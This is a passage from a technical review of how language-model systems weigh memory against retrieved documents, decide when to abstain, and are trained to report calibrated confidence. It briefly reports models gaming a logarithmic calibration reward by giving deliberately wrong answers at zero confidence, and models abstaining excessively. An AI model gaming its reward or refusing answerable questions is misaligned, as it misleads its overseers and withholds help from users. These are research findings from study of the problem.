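E is the evidence about this particular question, such as the model's confidence. ρ_d is the share of disagreements in which the document is right, and ρ_m is the share in which the model's memory is right. Evidence that is equally likely whether the document or the memory is right multiplies the odds by 1, so it doesn't help choose between them.

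The size of the disagreement between a document and the model doesn't help show whether the model's own answer is right. AdaCAD, a method for generating text, gives a document more influence the more it changes the model's next-word probabilities. Pham and Tran measured that influence in Llama-3.1-8B when the document was wrong. The influence averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when that answer was wrong, a difference well within the margin of error. On questions the model could answer from memory, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 70% of the time when the document was wrong, compared with 20% for a plain prompt.

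Confidence in the internal answer does help. Suppose the model gives 1932 for the Sydney Harbour Bridge with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.7, and the document gives 1923. Both answers cannot be right, which leaves three cases:

| | Half of documents right | Nine in ten right |
|---|---|---|
| Only memory right | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| Only document right | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
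| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Probability that 1932 is right | 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54 | 0.07 / 0.37 = 0.19 |
| Probability that 1923 is right | 0.15 / 0.65 = 0.23 | 0.27 / 0.37 = 0.73 |

At the same confidence of 0.7, the model should answer from memory in one collection and from the document in the other. In general, memory is the better choice when p(1 − π) > (1 − p)π, where p is the model's internal confidence and π is the share of documents that are right. This simplifies to p > π, so the threshold for internal confidence should equal π.

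The calculation assumes that the two sources make mistakes independently, and that two wrong answers never match. Their mistakes are often correlated, because obscure subjects are both hard for the model and poorly covered on the web. If half the documents are right but both sources are wrong on 25% of questions like this one, instead of 15%, the probability that 1932 is right falls from 0.54 to 0.45, and the probability that neither answer is right rises from 0.23 to 0.45.

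A developer can estimate π by checking a sample of documents. If 80 out of 100 are right, the estimate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Separate estimates for manuals, news and forum posts are more useful than one average. The developer can also measure ρ_d and ρ_m directly, without assuming independence, by checking only cases where the sources disagree.

### What an adjustable system gained

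Pham and Tran built a system that takes π as a setting. The model first writes short factual notes from memory, and a small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. The model then reads the notes and the document and reports what each source supports. A trained classifier gives every candidate answer a probability, and the program adjusts the probabilities of the document's answers for the current π:

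logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

The logit of a probability is its log-odds, and π₀ is the share of correct documents in the training data, 25%. If the classifier gives a document's answer a probability of 0.4 and π is now 75%, the odds rise ninefold, from 2:3 to 6:1, and the new probability is 0.86. The formula leaves the probability of the internal answer unchanged, although that probability should fall as π rises when the two answers disagree.

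The main test, GRACE, pairs each question with several versions of the same facts from Wikidata, a public database. Some versions are correct and others contain a false answer. The table shows how many points the system gained over the best other method at each mix of correct and false versions, with π set to the true share.

| Share of right documents | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
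| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.7 | 25.8 | 21.3 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7 | 11.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.7 |

The gains almost vanish when nearly every document is right, because following the document is then close to optimal. With Llama, the gain was no longer statistically clear when 75% of documents were right. The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers developed the system on the same kind of data, and a real developer would have only an estimate of π.

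The system did worse on new kinds of questions. On a set about housing law, where the model answered 60% of the questions wrongly, the system scored 2.0 with Qwen, compared with 11.4 for the plain prompt. The system protects the model's knowledge, so it helps little when the model lacks that knowledge.

On ClashEval, where most of the documents had been altered, the system scored −29.1 with Llama. That was 11 points better than the plain prompt, but a method that ignored the documents and abstained on 62% of questions scored −9.5. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0. The classifier's confidence averaged 0.49, but only 18% of the answers were right. Setting π correctly can't make up for such poor calibration on unfamiliar material.

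### Whether the argument covers self-guided selection

Pham and Tran count self-guided selection as a fixed rule, which is reasonable if the prompt stays the same and doesn't include the share of right documents. The model may reason carefully about each document, but its average score still lies on a straight line between its scores with right and wrong documents. Better reasoning can raise the whole line, and a model that judges documents very well might leave little room for improvement, whatever the share of right documents.

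The tests did not include either of the self-guided procedures that Huang and colleagues proposed, or most of their rules. The nearest equivalent was the plain prompt, which told the model not to treat either source as automatically authoritative or follow it blindly. With this prompt, the model still scored −63.9 when the documents were wrong. However, the researchers turned off the model's extended reasoning, so a newer model with reasoning on might do much better.

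A developer can also state the share of accurate documents in the prompt, for example "About nine in ten documents in this collection are accurate." The procedure is then no longer fixed, so the argument does not apply to it. We don't know whether models would give such a statement the right weight, and their weak response to announced penalties is a reason for doubt. A program can do the calculation exactly instead.

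### When to return no answer

Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. If q is the probability that the best candidate is right, answering has an expected score of

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

This is above zero only when q is above 0.5, so the program should abstain when q is 0.5 or lower. In the bridge example, it returns 1932 if 50% of the documents are right (q = 0.54) and 1923 if 90% are right (q = 0.73). If 70% are right, each answer has a probability of 0.41, and the program should return neither. With an internal confidence of 0.7, abstaining is best when between 57% and 77% of the documents are right.

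If a wrong answer loses λ points, answering is worthwhile when q exceeds a cut-off of λ/(1 + λ), the formula Wang and colleagues used in their penalty experiments. A penalty of 3 gives a cut-off of 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Wu and colleagues instead start from a chosen cut-off t, which implies a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If abstaining earns g points, for instance because a person then handles the question well, the cut-off becomes (λ + g)/(1 + λ).

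These formulas need calibrated probabilities, and stated confidence is often poorly calibrated. Wu and colleagues tested twelve models on SimpleQA and found expected calibration errors from 49% to 84%. With errors that large, a cut-off of 50% would let most wrong answers through, so the developer should first recalibrate the confidence on labelled questions.

### Announcing the payoffs to the model

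A prompt can also describe the payoffs and let the model decide whether to answer. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point and "I don't know" earned 0.4. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. After each "I don't know", the model gave its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

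The table shows results on 14,267 PopQA questions, answered without documents. The alternative to announcing payoffs was a fixed rule that ranked answers by stated confidence and kept the same share of them.

| Model | Share answered | Wrong among answers, payoffs announced | Wrong among answers, fixed rule | Wrong with a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% | 53.3% |
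| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% | 68.3% |

With the plain prompt, the models answered at least 96% of the questions, so both methods of abstaining removed many errors. Neither method was consistently better. The fixed rule worked better with GPT-5 mini, which ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and announcing the payoffs was clearly better only with the old Llama model. Even then, more than half of Llama's answers were wrong, so it would have scored higher by answering no questions at all.

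Simply allowing the models to say "I don't know" gave much less predictable results. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and Llama only 0.2%. Asking the models to state their confidence seems to prevent some of this excessive caution. When Zong and colleagues removed the confidence request from the full prompt, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 56% to 25%.

The models did not calculate when to answer from the payoffs. Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.2 to 0.8 should raise the cut-off, the confidence needed to answer, from 60% to 90%, but GPT-5 mini answered 59% of questions at the lower reward and 61% at the higher one. In a version without the principles, the researchers offered 40 points for "I don't know" and 1 for a right answer. The model should then never answer, but it answered about two-thirds of the questions for which its answer was right. Announced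 payoffs can make a model more cautious, but a developer who needs a particular cut-off should apply it outside the model.

### Allowing for two unreliable sources

A program that chooses between memory and a document also needs the option of rejecting both. SABER, a system from Zhu and colleagues, estimates separately whether each source leads to a right answer. It works as follows:

1. The program records the model's internal activity when it reads the question alone.
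2. The model writes three chains of reasoning from memory and three from the document.
3. The model evaluates each chain, and the program averages its internal activity over the chains from each source.
4. Two small trained classifiers use these records to estimate the probability that the internal answer is right and the probability that the context answer is right.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the program returns the only answer rated above the cut-off, the higher-rated answer if both are above it, or "I don't know" if neither is. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues added an "I don't know" option to several prompts. The implicit self-guided prompt had the best score of these prompts with all four models. The score in the table is the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.

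| Model | Score: SABER | Score: best prompt | Answered: SABER | Answered: best prompt | Wrong among answers: SABER | Wrong among answers: best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 25.4 | 65.0% | 59.8% | 16.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.4 | 18.8 | 58.5% | 81.6% | 12.9% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.5 | 11.4 | 58.6% | 70.7% | 17.2% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.6 | 7.6 | 60.0% | 73.0% | 17.0% | 44.8% |

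With Llama-3.1-8B, SABER answered more questions and made fewer errors. The model abstained poorly when prompts asked it to judge a source. With the explicit self-guided prompt, Llama-3.1-8B answered 97% of questions, and more than half of those answers were wrong.

Part of SABER's advantage comes from training its classifiers on labelled examples from the same collection of datasets, while the prompts used no such examples. The classifiers also learned how often documents were right in that collection, so the argument about fixed rules applies to SABER too. In principle, a developer could adjust SABER's probabilities for a new π, but nobody has tested this. SABER also needs access to the model's internal activity, which rules out most commercial models.

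*When to Trust Context* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines a debate with token-probability confidence. One copy of the model is given the document and defends its answer. Another copy is given only the question and argues that the document is misleading. A third reads the debate and decides whether the document is reasonable. If so, the program returns the context answer. Otherwise, it returns the internal answer if that answer's confidence is at least 0.90, and abstains if not.

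On ClashEval questions with equal numbers of right and altered documents, this gate was 74.6% accurate with GPT-4o, compared with 70.8% for the best debate without it. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 72.6% and 64.2%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gate did worse, at 69.8% compared with 72.7%. The scoring gave credit only for exactly right answers, so these figures do not measure whether the program abstained on the right questions.

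The length of a debate also affects accuracy. In an ordinary debate with GPT-4o, going from one round to five raised accuracy from 70% to 96% when the documents were correct, but lowered it from 57% to 45% when they had been altered. More rounds made the judge more willing to accept the document, whether or not it was true.

### Passing a question to a larger model

When a model's confidence is too low, a program can send the question to a stronger model before declining to answer. Chen, Chen and Yen (2026), in *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference*, start with a small model and use two checks. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity predicts whether the model can answer the question, and the program reads the probability the model gives to its chosen option. If the classifier's score is too low or that probability is below 0.9, the program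 sends the question to the next larger model.

On MMLU, this generally reduced computation by 20% to 40% at similar accuracy. Passing questions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one gave 83.2% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for the large model alone, with 36% less computation and 33% less running time. Using the 70-billion-parameter model before GPT-4o cut GPT-4o's output by 60% and slightly raised accuracy, but that reduction doesn't account for running the Llama model.

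The method saved little on the harder GPQA questions. The classifier left only 21 of 448 questions to the 8-billion-parameter model, and the reported saving was 4%. That figure seems to leave out the cost of first running the small model on every question, which is about 11% of the cost of running the large one and more than the saving from 21 questions.

Chen and colleagues did not use stated confidence. With that method, a small model that gives nearly every answer a top rating would answer nearly every question. The tests also did not include cases where a document contradicted what the model had learned in training. A larger model may know more, but the same false page can still mislead it.

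### Faulty grading can select the wrong rule

Choosing a cut-off or recalibrating confidence requires labelled answers, and errors in those labels can make the wrong method look better. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows how this happens with exact-match grading, which accepts an answer only if it matches a listed reference.

One study had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B answer open-ended questions and state their confidence. It used exact-match labels to compare four rules for setting the confidence (the raw value, two recalibrated versions and a constant) and kept whichever had the lowest Brier score. On 141 new answers, the chosen rules scored 0.239 better than raw confidence under exact-match grading, but 0.103 worse when people graded the same answers.

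Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 right answers, often because they used different wording, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Each rejected right answer favours whichever rule had less confidence in it. For two rules a and b, the shift in their Brier comparison is

−2 × average of (pₐ − p_b)(s − y)

where pₐ and p_b are the two confidences, s is the grade and y is the true result. In one case, recalibration had lowered the confidence in a right answer from 1.00 to 0.72. Marking that answer wrong contributed −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, which made recalibration look much better than it was.

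Rules chosen this way abstain too often. At a cut-off of 0.8, they accepted 57 fewer right answers per 100 than raw confidence did, and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. The effect was much weaker when Feng and colleagues repeated the test on fresh questions. There, the chosen rule was only 0.017 worse, which could be chance. Grading errors can therefore reverse the choice of rule without showing in the measured scores, though they don't always reverse it.

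The same errors would distort an estimate of π, since rejecting right answers from documents makes the documents look less reliable than they are. In the researchers' development data, a language model that compared 624 answers with the references wrongly accepted only 5 and wrongly rejected 66. A developer can therefore usually trust the matches and avoid most of these errors by having a person check only the answers that don't match.

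## Training models to report and use their confidence

Developers can try to improve self-guided selection by training a model to reason to the right answer when its memory and a document disagree. They can also try to train the model to state a confidence that matches its accuracy, which helps any fixed rule that uses the stated confidence.

### Training the choice

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to choose better with a method they call CR-DPO (confidence reasoning direct preference optimization). The model learns from pairs of explanations that it writes itself, with one preferred and one rejected in each pair.

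Suppose the model correctly remembers that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, but the document says 1923. The researchers tell the model that its answer is right and ask it to explain why the document is wrong. They use this as the preferred explanation. They then falsely tell the model that the document is right and use its argument for 1923 as the rejected explanation. When the model's own answer is wrong, they supply a correct document and prefer the explanation that supports the document.

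Training then minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)]) − α × log p(preferred)

Δ is the change in an explanation's log probability since training began, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first term rewards the model for favouring the preferred explanation over the rejected one. With this term alone, the model could score well by making both explanations less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability fell faster. The second term prevents this by rewarding a high probability for the preferred explanation. The researchers set β to 0.1 and α to 1.

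They trained on about 18,000 questions from four of their six question sets. The table shows the results in percent, averaged over all six.

| Method | Right documents | Wrong documents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit self-guided, untrained | 79.5 | 27.5 | 53.5 |
| Internal threshold, tuned for each set | 81.8 | 39.4 | 60.6 |
| Explicit self-guided, after CR-DPO | 82.5 | 42.3 | 62.4 |

Training improved accuracy with both correct and wrong documents, so the model did not simply learn to reject documents more often. With wrong documents, its accuracy came close to 47.4%, the limit set by its own knowledge. But training beat the tuned threshold by only 1.8 points, which could be chance, and it needed far more labelled questions.

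The gains were smaller on FreshQA and ClashEval, the two sets left out of training. The average score on these two sets rose from 43.9% to 49.8%, about what a program would get by following every document. The implicit procedure scored 48.8% without training.

### Which parts of the training mattered

To find out what made CR-DPO work, the researchers changed one part at a time. They started from a simpler version that used one pair of explanations per question instead of two and scored 61.5%.

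| Change | Effect on average score |
|---|---|
| Train on final answers, without written reasoning | −7.5 |
| Imitate preferred explanations, without rejected ones | −5.5 |
| Leave out RedditQA | +0.2 |
| Train on TriviaQA only | −4.5 |
| Train on TriviaQA only, with explanations by GPT-4o | −6.2 |

Without written reasoning, training lowered the average score to 54.1%, from 55.7% for the untrained implicit procedure. TriviaQA improved greatly, but NaturalQA fell from 50.9% to 38.7% even though the training included it. Written reasoning often makes small models choose worse, but this result suggests that they can learn to use it well.

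Training Llama on explanations written by GPT-4o worked slightly worse than training it on its own explanations, by 1.7 points on average. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's explanations cite facts Llama does not know, so imitating them teaches Llama to make claims it cannot support. This comparison used only TriviaQA for training, and the gap might differ with more varied data.

Varied training data also helped on unfamiliar questions. Leaving out RedditQA raised scores on the three remaining training sets by an average of 2.5 points, but lowered the score on each of the two unseen sets by 2.5 points.

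### Rewarding an accurate number

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model only for a correct answer. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses this reward:

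reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 50%, the scores are 0.75 and −0.25.

If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

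The second property depends on the choice of penalty. A logarithmic penalty also rewards truthful confidence, but it penalizes doubtful answers too heavily. If the chance of being right is below about 65%, the model scores higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. In a small prediction game, a model trained with this penalty gave an invalid answer almost every time. This did not happen on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but accuracy there fell to zero when the model was trained with the Brier penalty and no reward for correctness.

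Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two-thirds of the questions. The model learned to write its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence. The table compares methods on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

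| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets accuracy | Other sets AUROC | Other sets ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
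| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. It also ranked answers better than the other methods on unfamiliar datasets, although token probability ranked them slightly better on HotpotQA. The separate classifier was as large as the model, so using it meant running two large models.

Changing the prompt reduced calibration error much less than training did. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis, which more than doubled the length of its responses.

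The newer Qwen3-8B also improved, but less on the training task. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, RLCR lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58. On the other datasets, AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.71.

### Training with changing penalties

Models change their behavior only slightly when a prompt announces a penalty for wrong answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train Qwen3-4B to adjust to the penalty. For each question, they chose a random confidence cut-off t, told it to the model, and deducted t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Even after training, the model's refusals hardly changed with the cut-off, and it refused too often when wrong answers carried no penalty.

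They then had the model state a confidence p, and a program gave the model's answer only if p was at least the cut-off t. To keep the rewards bounded, they gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. Averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, the reward is 2p − p² when the answer is right and −p² when it is wrong. This equals the RLCR reward. Training with this reward therefore covers every possible penalty at once, and the developer can choose the cut-off later.

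The researchers trained the model on mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.72 before training, 0.79 after training for correctness alone and 0.90 after training with the new reward. GPT-5, a much stronger model from 2025, got 68% of the problems right, compared with 40% for the trained model, but GPT-5's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.71.

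Some of this skill carried over to the factual questions in SimpleQA. AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, and calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, fell from 0.82 to 0.46. The model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, and with an error still that large, its confidence was far too high to use as a probability.

### Separate credit for the answer and the confidence

RLCR gives each response a single reward covering both its answer and its confidence, although one can be good and the other bad. Training samples several responses to a question and makes every token in the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose all the responses are wrong, but one states 5% confidence and the others state 90%. The response stating 5% gets the highest reward, so training reinforces its faulty solution along with its sensible confidence.

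In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) separated the training signals for correctness and confidence. Tokens in the solution get credit only for correctness, and tokens in the uncertainty analysis and rating get credit only for the accuracy of the confidence. The method compares each confidence rating with those of other responses that had the same outcome, right or wrong, because otherwise a rating could score well merely by following an easy, correct solution.

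Separate credit gave results close to RLCR's. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, it had an accuracy of 75.1% and an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 75.0% and 0.914 for RLCR. On the much harder AIME problems, RLCR had the better AUROC, 0.942 against 0.902.

Separate credit made a bigger difference with the logarithmic penalty. With a single combined reward, the model often learned to say it could not determine the answer and to state near-zero confidence. With separate credit, refusing no longer helped the solution's score, and accuracy on MATH500 reached 76.7% after twice as many training steps. The main advantage of separate credit is therefore more freedom in choosing the reward, since it did not clearly improve the confidence score.

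### Voting with trained confidence

Wu, Liu and colleagues note that even perfectly calibrated confidence may not help a program choose between answers to the same question. For example, a model might give one right answer and one wrong answer, each with a confidence of 1/2.

The Brier reward favours a model that can tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Stating a confidence of 1/2 for both earns an average reward of 0.25, while stating 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one earns 0.50. But a model can earn much of the available reward by recognising hard questions. The AUROCs in these experiments compare answers across questions, so they do not measure how much better the models became at telling apart right and wrong answers to the same question.

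Voting tests give more direct evidence. Damani and colleagues drew repeated samples from the RLCR model and averaged the results over seven datasets. Weighting votes by stated confidence was more accurate than a plain vote, returning the most confident answer, or weighting votes by token probability. However, they did not compare these results with votes weighted by the confidence of a model without RLCR training, so the benefit may not have come from the training. Taubenfeld and colleagues had already found small gains from confidence-weighted voting with models that had no such training.

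In a similar comparison on BeyondAIME, Wu, Liu and colleagues found that selecting answers by the confidence of a model trained with their method worked better than a plain vote, and better than using the confidence of a model trained only for correctness.

*Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of what training contributes. The team, which is different from the one behind CR-DPO, trained models to make P(True) match a score based on agreement among samples, which requires no labelled answers. They then compared votes weighted by P(True) from before training with votes weighted by P(True) from after training, using the same sampled answers, an average of 16 per question.

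Across nine combinations of model and dataset, training raised the accuracy of the weighted vote by only 0.2 points on average and never by more than 0.6. With Qwen2.5-7B on an object-counting task, it lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.72 to 0.06, but accuracy rose only from 80.8% to 81.2%, the same as a plain vote. One likely reason is that the training taught the models to predict agreement, which a vote already counts.

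Training helped more in one case where the program kept sampling until an answer's confidence reached a fixed cut-off, then returned that answer. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the counting task, trained confidence raised accuracy from 64.8% to 70.8%. In the other eight combinations, accuracy again changed by 0.6 points or less.

Once confidence is reasonably well calibrated, improving the answers may matter more than calibrating it further. Pavlenko and colleagues tested a version of their method that had a lower ECE on MATH500 (0.020 against 0.032) but also lower accuracy (72.7% against 75.1%), and its weighted votes were less accurate.

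### Teaching Gemma from ten samples

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested an approach that needs less compute on Gemma 3 4B, a small model that gave near-maximum confidence for 98% of its answers. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Each training example paired the model's most common answer to a question with a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

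The paper calls this target self-consistency, but calculating it requires an answer key. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, sample agreement is 100%, but the target is 5%. The ten-sample score had an AUROC of 0.999 because it was calculated using which samples were right.

The preregistered plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was correct, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets, and the model learned to state high confidence every time. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The experiment stopped there under the preregistered rules.

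A later, unplanned attempt used all 2,000 questions, and AUROC on 1,000 new trivia questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidences scored 0.501, so the improvement came from the confidence targets and not just from practice with the format.

The trained model stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%, so the numbers separated answers that were probably wrong from those that were probably right, but they were not accurate probabilities. Two answers would often get the same number, so a program could not use it to choose between them. The training also paired each question with only one answer, so it included no examples of how confidence should differ between two answers to the same question.

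Accuracy again fell to about 50%, so learning from wrong answers was probably not the main cause of the drop. By comparison, a simple classifier trained on the original model's internal activity had an AUROC of 0.805 and left the answers unchanged.

On MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. The model is unlikely to have learned that much from 2,000 trivia questions. The training also changed how it wrote its answers, which may have helped it express knowledge it already had.

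### When training is worth its cost

The computing power needed for training varies widely. The Gemma experiment ran on one consumer graphics card. CR-DPO used four workstation cards and adjusted only a small set of added weights. RLCR drew 32 responses to each of 20,000 questions, or 640,000 responses in total. All three also needed thousands of questions with known answers.

Anyone who can train an open model can also read its token probabilities. To be worthwhile, training therefore has to beat a tuned cut-off on those probabilities or a small classifier, not just the percentages the model states before training. When models choose between memory and a document, CR-DPO did not clearly beat the tuned cut-off. For voting over many samples, the test of Self-Calibration suggests training the confidence adds very little.

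Training is easier to justify when the confidence value itself matters, for example when a program abstains or passes a question to a person if confidence is below a threshold. It is also worthwhile when a developer already plans to use reinforcement learning, because adding a Brier penalty requires little beyond the extra text. A service that answers millions of questions may also save money, because one confidence rating from a trained model can replace some repeated sampling.

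These benefits are smaller on unfamiliar data. RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on other datasets, where the model still sometimes gave high confidence to several conflicting answers. Training can also make answers less accurate. One RLCR model, trained first on sample uncertainty analyses and then on mathematics, got 43.8% of questions right on other subjects, compared with 52.5% for a model trained only for correctness. It often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

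The fine-tuned self-judge failed in a similar way, rejecting nearly every answer on new question sets. A developer should therefore train on several kinds of questions and hold back at least one other kind for testing. The test should measure accuracy as well as confidence, and compare the trained model with the original model and a tuned cut-off. If the system will choose between memory and documents, the test should also include false documents. RLCR's training removed useful paragraphs but did not add false ones, so its results do not show how the model's confidence would change if it read a convincing page with the wrong date for the bridge.
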